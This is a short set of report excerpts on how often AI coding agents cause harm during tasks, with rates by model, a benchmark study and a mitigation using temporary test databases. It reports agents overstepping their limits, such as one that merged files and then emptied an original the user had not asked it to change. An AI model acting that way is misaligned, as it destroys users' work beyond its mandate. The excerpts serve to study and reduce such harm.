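Newer models may cause harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same set. Another 30 replications had no usable result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and a setup error excluded the remaining 15.

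Stronger models can still do hidden damage while completing a task. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave several frontier agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 150 harmless coding requests. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% they both completed the task and caused the harm being tested for. One agent, for example, correctly merged two files and then emptied one of the originals, which the user hadn't asked it to change. The 58% rate doesn't predict ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm.

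A company can estimate the share of hazardous tasks from its own systems. For the Replit hazard, it could count the projects whose tests connect to a production database and how often agents work on those projects. It could then give those tests a temporary database, as in the control, where none of the 15 sessions lost a record.
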